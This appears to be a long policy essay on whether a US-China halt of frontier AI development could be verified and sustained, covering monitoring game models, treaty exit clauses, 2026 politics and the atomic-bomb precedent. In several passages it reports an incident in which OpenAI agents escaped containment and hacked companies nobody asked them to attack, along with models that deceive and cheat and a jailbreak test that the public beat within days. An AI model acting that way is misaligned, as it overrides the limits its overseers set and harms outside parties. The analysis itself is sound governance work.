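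If a cheater is caught in time, the other country restarts and the cheater ends up in a race, with a payoff of 1.0. A cheater who isn't caught gets 3.2, and a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating is therefore worth no more than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. With a 12-month window, that requires monitoring that would uncover an ongoing breach within 31 months on average. A shorter window requires better monitoring.

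Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At Gan's assumed price, this pays for monitoring that uncovers a breach about once every 18 months. That is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

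Deterring a cheater takes much less monitoring than reliably stopping one. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breach at the start would still have about an even chance of success. A government that can't accept those odds would need far more monitoring than either country in the example would buy.

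Changing one input at a time gives the following dates:

| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and verify it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
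| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

The 31.8 months are effectively the whole pause, because only about four months remain after that and the leader restarts on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. When Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring. Verifying the safety research would add to the monitoring bill, but the agreement would still last longer if the increase were less than 27 percent.

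The agreement holds for less time if the rivals are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the baseline price, though both would at half that price. The window also shrinks if the follower does more of its own research and so needs less diffusion, even if it is still six months behind. China's growing production of its own chips could have this effect, so an agreement might be harder to keep if it is signed in a few years rather than now.

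Plan A's pause would last five years and begin only after companies in many countries had caught up with the frontier. For two equal countries, Gan's result depends on how large a secret lead would be decisive. If it takes a lead of 12 months' progress at full speed, both countries would keep the agreement until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, neither would keep it at all.

### Feasibility that falls with time

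Gan works out whether both governments could have reason to keep the agreement in any given month. The benefit of keeping it shrinks as the pause goes on. After paying for just enough monitoring, each country's payoff is 0.64 higher than in a race at the start of the pause, 0.30 higher in month 12 and only 0.04 higher in month 18. By month 24 it is 0.30 lower. Nobody knows the true payoffs, so the smaller the estimated benefit, the more likely the agreement is to turn out not to be worth keeping.

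Suppose negotiators think monitoring is equally likely to cost half of Gan's figure, the figure itself or double. The chance that the agreement is worth keeping for both sides is then two in three until month 18.9, and one in three from then until month 31.8. If engineers could rule out the highest cost before anyone signed, leaving the other two equally likely, the agreement would certainly be worth keeping until month 18.9, with an even chance from then until month 31.8. Work done now could therefore make a halt more stable, even if the halt begins years later.

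The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to assess what such measures could and couldn't achieve. Better security at American labs would also help by slowing diffusion. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

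These chances are upper limits, because an agreement that both sides have reason to keep can still fail. In Gan's game, racing remains an equilibrium regardless of monitoring, since both governments will race if each expects the other to.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the follower's payoff from a joint pause were 2.25 instead of 2.5, the catch-up time needed would rise to about 12.2 months, and the agreement would fail from the first day. The follower's payoff may be too high. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A pause that freezes a six-month gap is arguably such a deal, yet Gan gives the follower half the control.

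How long the agreement lasts depends just as much on the assumed risks. The game uses 10, 20 and 40 percent because Gan wants the risks as governments perceive them, which are lower than those in the simulation. If a race had an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a leader who caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. At the baseline cost, both would keep the agreement only from then until month 10.4. With a much lower risk, the threat is believable at once, but there is less to gain from pausing, and at 28 percent the agreement lasts about three days.

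Deterrence by threatening to race therefore works best when governments think racing is dangerous, but not too dangerous. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a government that understood the danger would not be tempted to cheat. Members of an agreement could also threaten something other than a race. The MIRI draft would let them sabotage or bomb a cheater's data centres, which a leading country might be willing to do even if it was unwilling to restart AI development.

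The assumed growth rate of compute is another weak point. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, defends the six-month doubling by pointing to Anthropic, whose spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. It calls this a fast case, since Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs. The world's AI compute has been doubling about every nine months, and refitting Gan's model to that rate moves the last date from month 18.9 to roughly month 26 or 27. Doubling the length of the full-speed period to 36 months has much less effect, moving the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

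The leader could also cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if it did. But the leader's chip stock would also grow, which would speed up its secret programme. When Gan lets the response window shrink in the same way, the date falls to month 12.4. The shrinking window seems the more realistic assumption, because an agreement that depends on American good behaviour would presumably look fragile to Beijing.

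Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections can expose a country's secrets. If Chinese inspectors in an American lab learned how its models worked, diffusion would speed up. Better monitoring could therefore shorten the window in which monitoring has to work.

Some omissions make the agreement look less stable than it would be. Gan treats the point when the follower passes the leader's frozen models as decisive, but in the simulation the leader still wins the race after being passed. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would have much less reason to cheat.

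The game also covers a single round of decisions, whereas real governments could renew an agreement and punish each other over many years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that each go slowly until one sees the other speed up, after which both race. Going slowly together can then be an equilibrium when the risk is high. But the firms in the model can see each other speed up, and rival governments can't count on that.

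### If the number of chips stopped growing

The window shrinks in Gan's model only because compute keeps growing. If both countries also stopped adding chips on the day the pause began, Gan's equation would give a catch-up time of about 15 months for a breach in any month of the pause, more than twice the 6.89 months needed. If governments waited a year before capping chips, the window would be about 10 months, which is still enough. A cap wouldn't make an agreement hold if monitoring cost twice as much, because both sides would then need a window of 13.79 months, and the follower's window after a breach by the leader is still assumed to be only 12 months.

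A cap would also make the restart slower, with progress resuming at about the speed it had before the pause. Without one, compute would grow 64-fold by month 36, and a leader restarting then would cover in 3.6 months what would otherwise have taken 18. Plan A has the same "dry tinder" problem, which the AI Futures Project would address partly through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's chips.

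The cheater could break the cap too, but it would need new chips, and governments can watch the few factories that make them. Better algorithms are harder to stop. Gan's model includes only the algorithmic gains that come with compute. If researchers outside the agreement's reach kept reducing the compute that training needs, the window would keep shrinking even with a cap.

The main drawback is that a cap would ration AI for ordinary customers, because serving more users of existing AI takes more chips, and chip makers would lose most of their growth. If this reduced each country's payoff from cooperating by even a tenth, the 12 months assumed for the leader's breach would no longer be quite enough. Slowing growth might be easier to agree on than stopping it, and would still gain time.

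### How an agreement ends

An agreement can end because its purpose has been fulfilled or because a member wants to leave early. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set a term and explain how a state may withdraw. Finke therefore distinguishes relaxation conditions, which trigger an increase in the compute developers may use, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. Gradual increases would avoid a sudden restart.

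Finke grades possible conditions on criteria that include accuracy (whether a condition captures the real level of risk) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell when it has been met).

| The limit rises when | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Developers can prepare to surge on the day |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | Others may dispute the reason |
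| There have been no AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage incidents to keep the limits, and safety below the limit may not carry over to stronger models |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | States may not want to create anything so powerful |
| Research and society are better prepared | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed on what counts as enough |

The most accurate condition for raising the limit is the hardest to write down. One candidate is that a capable model must resist determined attempts to make it produce harmful content. Finke describes a test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

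Finke proposes starting with restrictions and setting the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke models this on the ozone treaties, where states first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later.

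This plan's weakness is that its limits would presumably lapse if the members deadlocked, because an extension needs agreement. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in force until members agree to change them. A great deal of compute could have built up by the end of the five years. At Gan's growth rate, the 18 months of progress that the pause had postponed would then take about one month, and at the slower rate of doubling every nine months it would take about two and a half. Five years is also more than three times as long as Gan's main example lasts.

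A member could leave sooner by citing extraordinary events that threatened its interests, as many arms treaties allow. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members don't recognise the withdrawal. Even without a clause allowing this, the general law of treaties sometimes lets a state leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks that an outside country gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members might qualify.

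Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because of such outsiders, and sets the notice period at four months for the same reason. A country outside the agreement might get enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time it finished. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less.

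Gan's figures also support a short notice period. If a government had to serve notice before answering a breach, the 12 months in the MIRI draft would take up the whole window on the first day of the pause and exceed it on every later day. Four months would still fit in month 24, but only if the government discovered the breach within 1.7 months. However, a four-month period would also give the remaining members only four months' warning when one of the two great powers decided to leave.

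## Whether political will can arrive in time

Inspections, thresholds and notice periods matter only if governments want an agreement. At the end of 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing wanted a halt, though many people with influence over them had begun to ask for something weaker. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions' slow response to AI to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a slow-moving tree, while an army cuts down his forest.

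Political will for a halt depends on company leaders, legislators, voters, investors and rival governments, all of whom can change their positions. Since the summer they have done so at different speeds, and not all in the same direction.

### A slowdown proposed by a leading company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI escape in July, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

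Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Plan A rests on the same idea.

The proposal has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and verifiable.

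The second step can't provide much time on its own. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, most of the "extra year or two" would have to come from the third step, which needs Beijing's cooperation.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading labs responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government,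 and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their call for a slowdown was a bid to capture regulators or an election stunt.

In a coordination game between labs, these replies matter more than the staff petition in July because they came from the people who decide. But the leaders agreed only on a direction. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, pointed out that the industry still had to decide what counts as a paced rate of research, which could mean a limit on capabilities, compute, or the share of resources that goes into new models. The companies would also need a way to check on one another, and a government willing to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and some people argue that the president could use it to stop an agreement to slow down.

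In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to the companies being in charge at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to want someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't count against having them. If anything, a leader gives up more by offering to slow down than a laggard does.

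Beijing rejected the idea, and its foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Trump showed no interest either. Singer attributes Beijing's response partly to its fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy, and thinks Beijing could change its position once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The two governments did talk, though. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, described a "unique moment of opportunity" for a deal to limit how many gigawatts of data centres each country could add, and compared such a deal to Nixon's visit to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House came away with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a promise to encourage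 more cooperation. A hotline is one of the early measures on MIRI's path to a halt, so this was progress, though of the easiest kind.

Amodei's position on a halt is still changing. According to Betz (2026), *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said in December that he would support a pause in frontier development if it were verifiable and global and included China. Binding China would address only one of the reasons he gave in November for calling a pause undesirable, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. So either he now gives the other reasons less weight, or he doesn't expect the condition to be met.

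### What governments have put on paper

Governments made several commitments and proposals between September and December. None of those already in force lets anyone stop frontier development.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by 22 countries at the UN | Adopted September 21 | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 29; voluntary | None |
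| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US Congress | Possibly, over American developers, if it becomes law |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | None in the plans so far |

The UN declaration, which Finland and Norway led, says AI must stay under human control. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes that week from the perspective of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stronger measures. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in a farewell address. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

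That refusal matters more than the number of countries on the other side. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, so in principle it could impose a halt, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A coalition that leaves out either of them therefore cannot impose a halt through the UN.

A week later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these controls into law. Trump called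 the accord "morally binding" and told the firms to police themselves, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates. The internal teams and outside auditors must be in place by December 31, but a company that misses that date faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

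The auditors could still be useful for a halt, because someone with access to the labs would have to verify it. But they will check whether a company's safety controls work, not how fast its models are improving, and no Chinese company signed. The federal centre that tests AI models is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its officials have recently had to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A foreign government would have trouble trusting findings that a rival's president might have influenced.

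The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on December 4 in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If a regulator could set that limit at or near zero, the United States would have the legal power to halt its own frontier development. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, it would fall about 15-fold in that time.

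Even so, Congress has moved quickly by its own standards. In June, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, though they too would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, Congress had three major proposals that included a power to block dangerous models and left stronger state laws in place, but none has become law.

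British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. In a statement from his office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The G20 makes no binding law, but the United States and China are both members. An agreement there on disclosing incidents would give the two governments practice at sharing unwelcome information with each other, which a halt would require on a much larger scale.

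The strongest power any government used over frontier models in 2026 was export controls, rather than any of these. The controls made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. The US government has no comparable tool for stopping research inside a lab.

### What the public wants

Public opinion has favoured caution for some time. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. About 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In October 2026 the polling centre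 AP-NORC headlined its results "Most adults think AI is developing too fast".

These answers are weaker support for a halt than they look. Gallup's question presented slower development as the tradeoff for safety, without saying how much slower or what people would give up. The institute's survey combined people who want a permanent ban and people who want proof of safety first in one answer, and the institute campaigns for the policy in that answer. Neither survey asked about relying on China to keep its side, the hardest feature of a halt.

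Public opinion was already favourable in 2025, so it can't explain why politicians moved in 2026. More likely, the issue became urgent enough to affect votes. Berkowitz noted in September, 51 days before the midterm elections, that data centres were unpopular, that people were panicking about doom scenarios, and that legislators had suddenly seen something to gain politically. Two days later, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If urgency is what changed, it can fade again even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

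### What pulls the other way

The money at stake is growing. Basu reports that on the day of the Accord, Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Listing these companies on the stock market would give pension funds and small savers a direct stake in continued growth, and they would lose money if governments agreed to a halt. Altman seems to see the difficulty, and has postponed OpenAI's listing until the company can "make confident safety decisions".

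Governments depend on the companies too. Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services on the morning he signed the Accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he also backed a rapid expansion of data centres that day, despite local opposition. Singer points out that American AI companies have become central partners in national security despite their quarrels. Under a halt, a government would keep today's models but lose the improvements it has planned for, and the companies would lose the growth their investors have paid for.

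Some of the lobbying now involves drafting bills. In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading control. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said these were sensible policies it had advocated since June.

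Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could close a policy window that had seemed wide open, because Congress would probably not return to the subject soon. The bill's wording would be a particular problem for a halt, because the case for a halt is that nobody knows how close the danger is, and a regulator who had to show an imminent risk from a particular model could never act on that uncertainty. In his November essay, six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for more, including legal speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. The company's public position has therefore become stricter, but a legislator who wants a weak law can still start from the draft bill.

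The rivalry with China is probably the obstacle that has eased least. Both governments rejected pacing within days of the proposal, and each can cite the other's refusal to justify its own.

Delay also gives companies time to adapt. Once a firm has paid for a way around a restriction, it has less to fear if the restriction fails and more to lose if governments close the gap, so cooperation gets harder. Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia's chips, for example, have invested in Huawei's. This is an argument for setting rules before workarounds exist. It is strongest for partial rules such as export controls, since companies could not use Huawei's chips to get around a joint halt. A government that starts with weak measures, hoping to strengthen them later, may therefore teach companies how to avoid the strong ones.

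### How long alarm lasts

Many people who want a halt expect an alarming incident to create the missing political will. The summer of 2026 gives some idea of the effect incidents can have. Times in the table start from OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked other companies.

| Date | Days since the disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | 7 | AI company staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
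| September 12 | 53 | Amodei proposes pacing; rival chief executives agree |
| September 23 | 64 | Company leaders brief the UN Security Council |
| September 29 | 70 | Trump and six companies sign the Accord |
| October 16 | 87 | Anthropic's draft bill leaks |
| December 3 | 135 | The task force and companies set dates for audits |
| December 31 | 163 | Outside auditors due |

The incident did create an opportunity for action. Amodei named it as one of two reasons for the September proposal, and the Accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The strongest statements came after about two months, but the first commitment with a deadline, which was to hire auditors, took more than four. In the 163 days between the disclosure and the auditors' deadline, efficiency gains at the sixfold yearly rate would have cut the compute needed for a given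 capability by more than half.

It is hard to tell how long the window would have lasted by itself. Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in August and September, which kept the subject in the news, and the elections gave legislators a reason to take it up. The window hadn't closed by December, since members of Congress were still publishing stronger bills. But the Accord had given officials who wanted to do less a way to call the matter settled. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

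The incident also led people to the most obvious remedies. Containment had failed during a test, so the government asked for better controls and audits. Nobody in power concluded that companies should stop making models more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that people would draw the wrong lesson from a warning. So far people have drawn a reasonable but narrow one. An incident that killed people might produce a broader response, but whether it included a halt would depend on what officials already believed about the source of the danger and whether they had a plan for a halt ready.

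### The atomic bomb, 1945–1968

The best-documented attempt to stop a dangerous technology in time followed a much greater shock. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons. The United States had the world's only bombs, about ten by that summer.

In March a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity corporation, published a plan. The group, whose technical advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could serve power stations or bombs, and governments would always be tempted to hide something. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe activities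 to nations. Inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions, since a national enrichment plant would be a breach whatever its purpose. The MIRI draft's list of approved training methods works in a similar way. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. A state that seized the ones on its territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead, so they would have time to respond.

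In June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen, presented a revised version to the UN. It added swift and sure punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto.

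Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have let foreign surveyors search Soviet territory for uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union blocked it in the Security Council.

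The first Soviet reactor began running within a week of that vote. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and spies were supplying it with American designs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech. By then the United States had around 200.

Whether this window was ever open depends on who was acting. The two governments together could have set up the authority in 1946, when there were few mines and fewer plants. But the United States alone would have had to persuade Stalin, who probably would not have given up the bomb on any terms Washington could have offered. Better American terms would have tested that, but they might not have changed the result.

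The failure ended the chance to prevent a second arsenal, and it also made verified abolition far harder, even if both governments sincerely wanted it. Inspectors could have accounted for nearly all the world's bomb material in 1946, because hardly any existed. Once several plants had been running for years, nobody could prove that a government had declared everything it had made. The Soviet Union conceded in its disarmament proposals of May 1955 that states could hide atomic weapons from any inspection, and American officials came to the same view.

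Narrower agreements were possible, but they took years. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that states didn't divert it to weapons. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within ten months they set up a hotline and agreed to ban all but underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members renounced them and accepted inspectors. Washington and Moscow could agree on this because neither had to give anything up and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have it in the 1970s, and nine have it today.

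If AI followed a similar sequence, a halt would fail, a long race would follow, and a treaty would then keep the most powerful systems in a few hands. That would probably take too long. Enriching uranium has become easier only slowly, so in 1968 it was still an industrial process that only governments could afford and that inspectors could find. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall more than 700-fold in six years. The 1968 treaty also depended on five governments being able to own nuclear weapons without anyone using them. If a superintelligence would escape its owner's control, a treaty that let five governments keep one would not help.

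In other ways the AI case is easier. In 1946 one side had the bomb and the other didn't, so whichever step came first favoured one of them. Neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence, so a halt would require both to stop short of building one, and neither would have to destroy anything first. The American lead of some months would still cause disputes, however. An AI halt would also face opposition from companies worth trillions of dollars, whereas hardly anyone in 1946 made a living from atomic energy.

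The most discouraging part of the comparison is that seeing what the bomb did to Hiroshima made Stalin want one sooner. Singer's hope that Beijing will change its mind when it sees catastrophic risk in its own models therefore depends on the kind of risk it sees. Evidence that AI is a devastating weapon would probably speed up the race. But both governments would have a reason to stop if they saw evidence that AI's makers can't control it, and the escape of OpenAI's agents was a small piece of such evidence.

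## Whether anyone has a duty now to keep a halt feasible

The US and Chinese governments don't currently want a halt, and hardly anyone expects them to begin one this year, but they may still have obligations about it now. If a halt would be right once it was possible, somebody may have a duty to make it possible, or at least to preserve the chance of one while governments decide. Gilabert, who has worked on this idea since 2011, calls such obligations dynamic duties.

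### A duty in two parts

An ordinary duty tells an agent what to achieve in its present circumstances. A dynamic duty tells it to change them. Southwood and Wiens define a dynamic duty to achieve an outcome O as a duty to do two things:

(a) turn the present circumstances into different ones, in which the agent would have a duty to achieve O, and

(b) achieve O in those new circumstances.

Suppose your salary is so small that it would be too much to ask you to give Oxfam $1,000 a month. You have no duty to give it, but you may have a dynamic duty to find a better-paid job and then give the money. If you never look for the job, you violate the dynamic duty but not a duty to give $1,000 a month, because you never had that duty on your old salary.

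The same reasoning applies to a government that lets the means of enforcement decay. If it says in 2032 that it can no longer find enough of the world's chips to enforce a halt, and this is true, it has no duty to halt. But it would have done wrong earlier by not keeping track of the chips when it could. Part (b) matters as well, so preparing for a halt does not excuse carrying on.

(If governments can make a halt feasible by 2030, then a halt by 2030 is arguably feasible already, and the duty is just an ordinary one with a long lead time. Gilabert thinks this is only a difference of terminology.)

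Gilabert mostly discusses agents who gain power, such as workers who won the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces. Preparing for a halt means building political will, but also slowing the loss of the technical means to carry one out.

Keeping a halt feasible can also mean giving up power. Gilabert notes that an agent can have a dynamic duty to make itself less powerful, and suggests the elimination of nuclear arsenals as an example. A government that moved its chips to sites its rival could inspect would lose much of its ability to race in secret, which would make a halt more feasible for both.

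### Choosing between a good step and a useful one

The step that looks best today may not lead towards a halt. Gilabert imagines an agent at the status quo, P, who can move at once to either Q or S. S is better than Q in itself, but the best outcome, R, can be reached only from Q. Celeste, the party leader from earlier, could join a coalition now and win some modest reforms, but her larger partner would then shape the agenda and block deeper ones. If she waits for the next election, she could lead the coalition herself, so she may do better to wait even though joining is the better next step.

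The draft bill that Anthropic showed to legislators could be an S, since it would give the government some power soon but might prevent a stronger law later. Waiting for a stronger bill would be a Q. Gilabert warns that a Q can also become permanent, or lead to a catastrophe that S would have avoided. A year without any federal law would matter if something went badly wrong during it.

A modest step can be designed to keep the larger one possible. Gilabert (2013), in *Response to my Critics*, discusses Thaddeus Stevens, a congressman who had campaigned for full racial equality. When the amendment abolishing slavery came up for a vote, pressing for equality might have broken the coalition behind it, so Stevens held back. The amendment passed with a clause that let Congress enforce it through further laws. Gilabert thinks Stevens was right, and that the clause was important because later reformers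 could build on it. A weak AI law would be easier to defend if it had a similar clause, such as one letting a regulator later limit how fast capabilities grow.

Gilabert adds that the racists who made the compromise necessary still had a duty to support full equality. Stevens treated their refusal as fixed only in the short term. Likewise, campaigners who settle for audits this year can still hold that governments have a duty to do more.

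### Whether a halt would be right

Nobody has a duty to preserve the means to do something that would be wrong or pointless even if it were easy. Gilabert distinguishes between evaluative and prescriptive judgments. An evaluative judgment about a halt is about whether governments should carry one out if they were certain to succeed.

Calling a halt undesirable is an evaluative judgment. People who would prefer careful development even to a halt that was certain to succeed have no dynamic duty to bring one about. But few people hold that view regardless of the facts. Amodei has called a pause undesirable, but he has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This implies that a halt would be right in some circumstances, and he doesn't know for certain that they won't arise.

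For someone in that position, the case for preparing rests on option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information. Roughly:

value of preparing = q × Δp × V − cost

Here q is the chance that a halt turns out to be right and that people learn this in time, Δp is how much preparation raises the chance that a halt would then succeed, and V is the value of a successful halt in that case. In the earlier toy example, building inspection tools raised the chance of success in year 6 from 0.12 to 0.30, so Δp is 0.18. If q is 10 percent, preparing is worth up to 1.8 percent of V. If a halt would prevent human extinction, even 1.8 percent of V would justify a very large budget for inspection tools.

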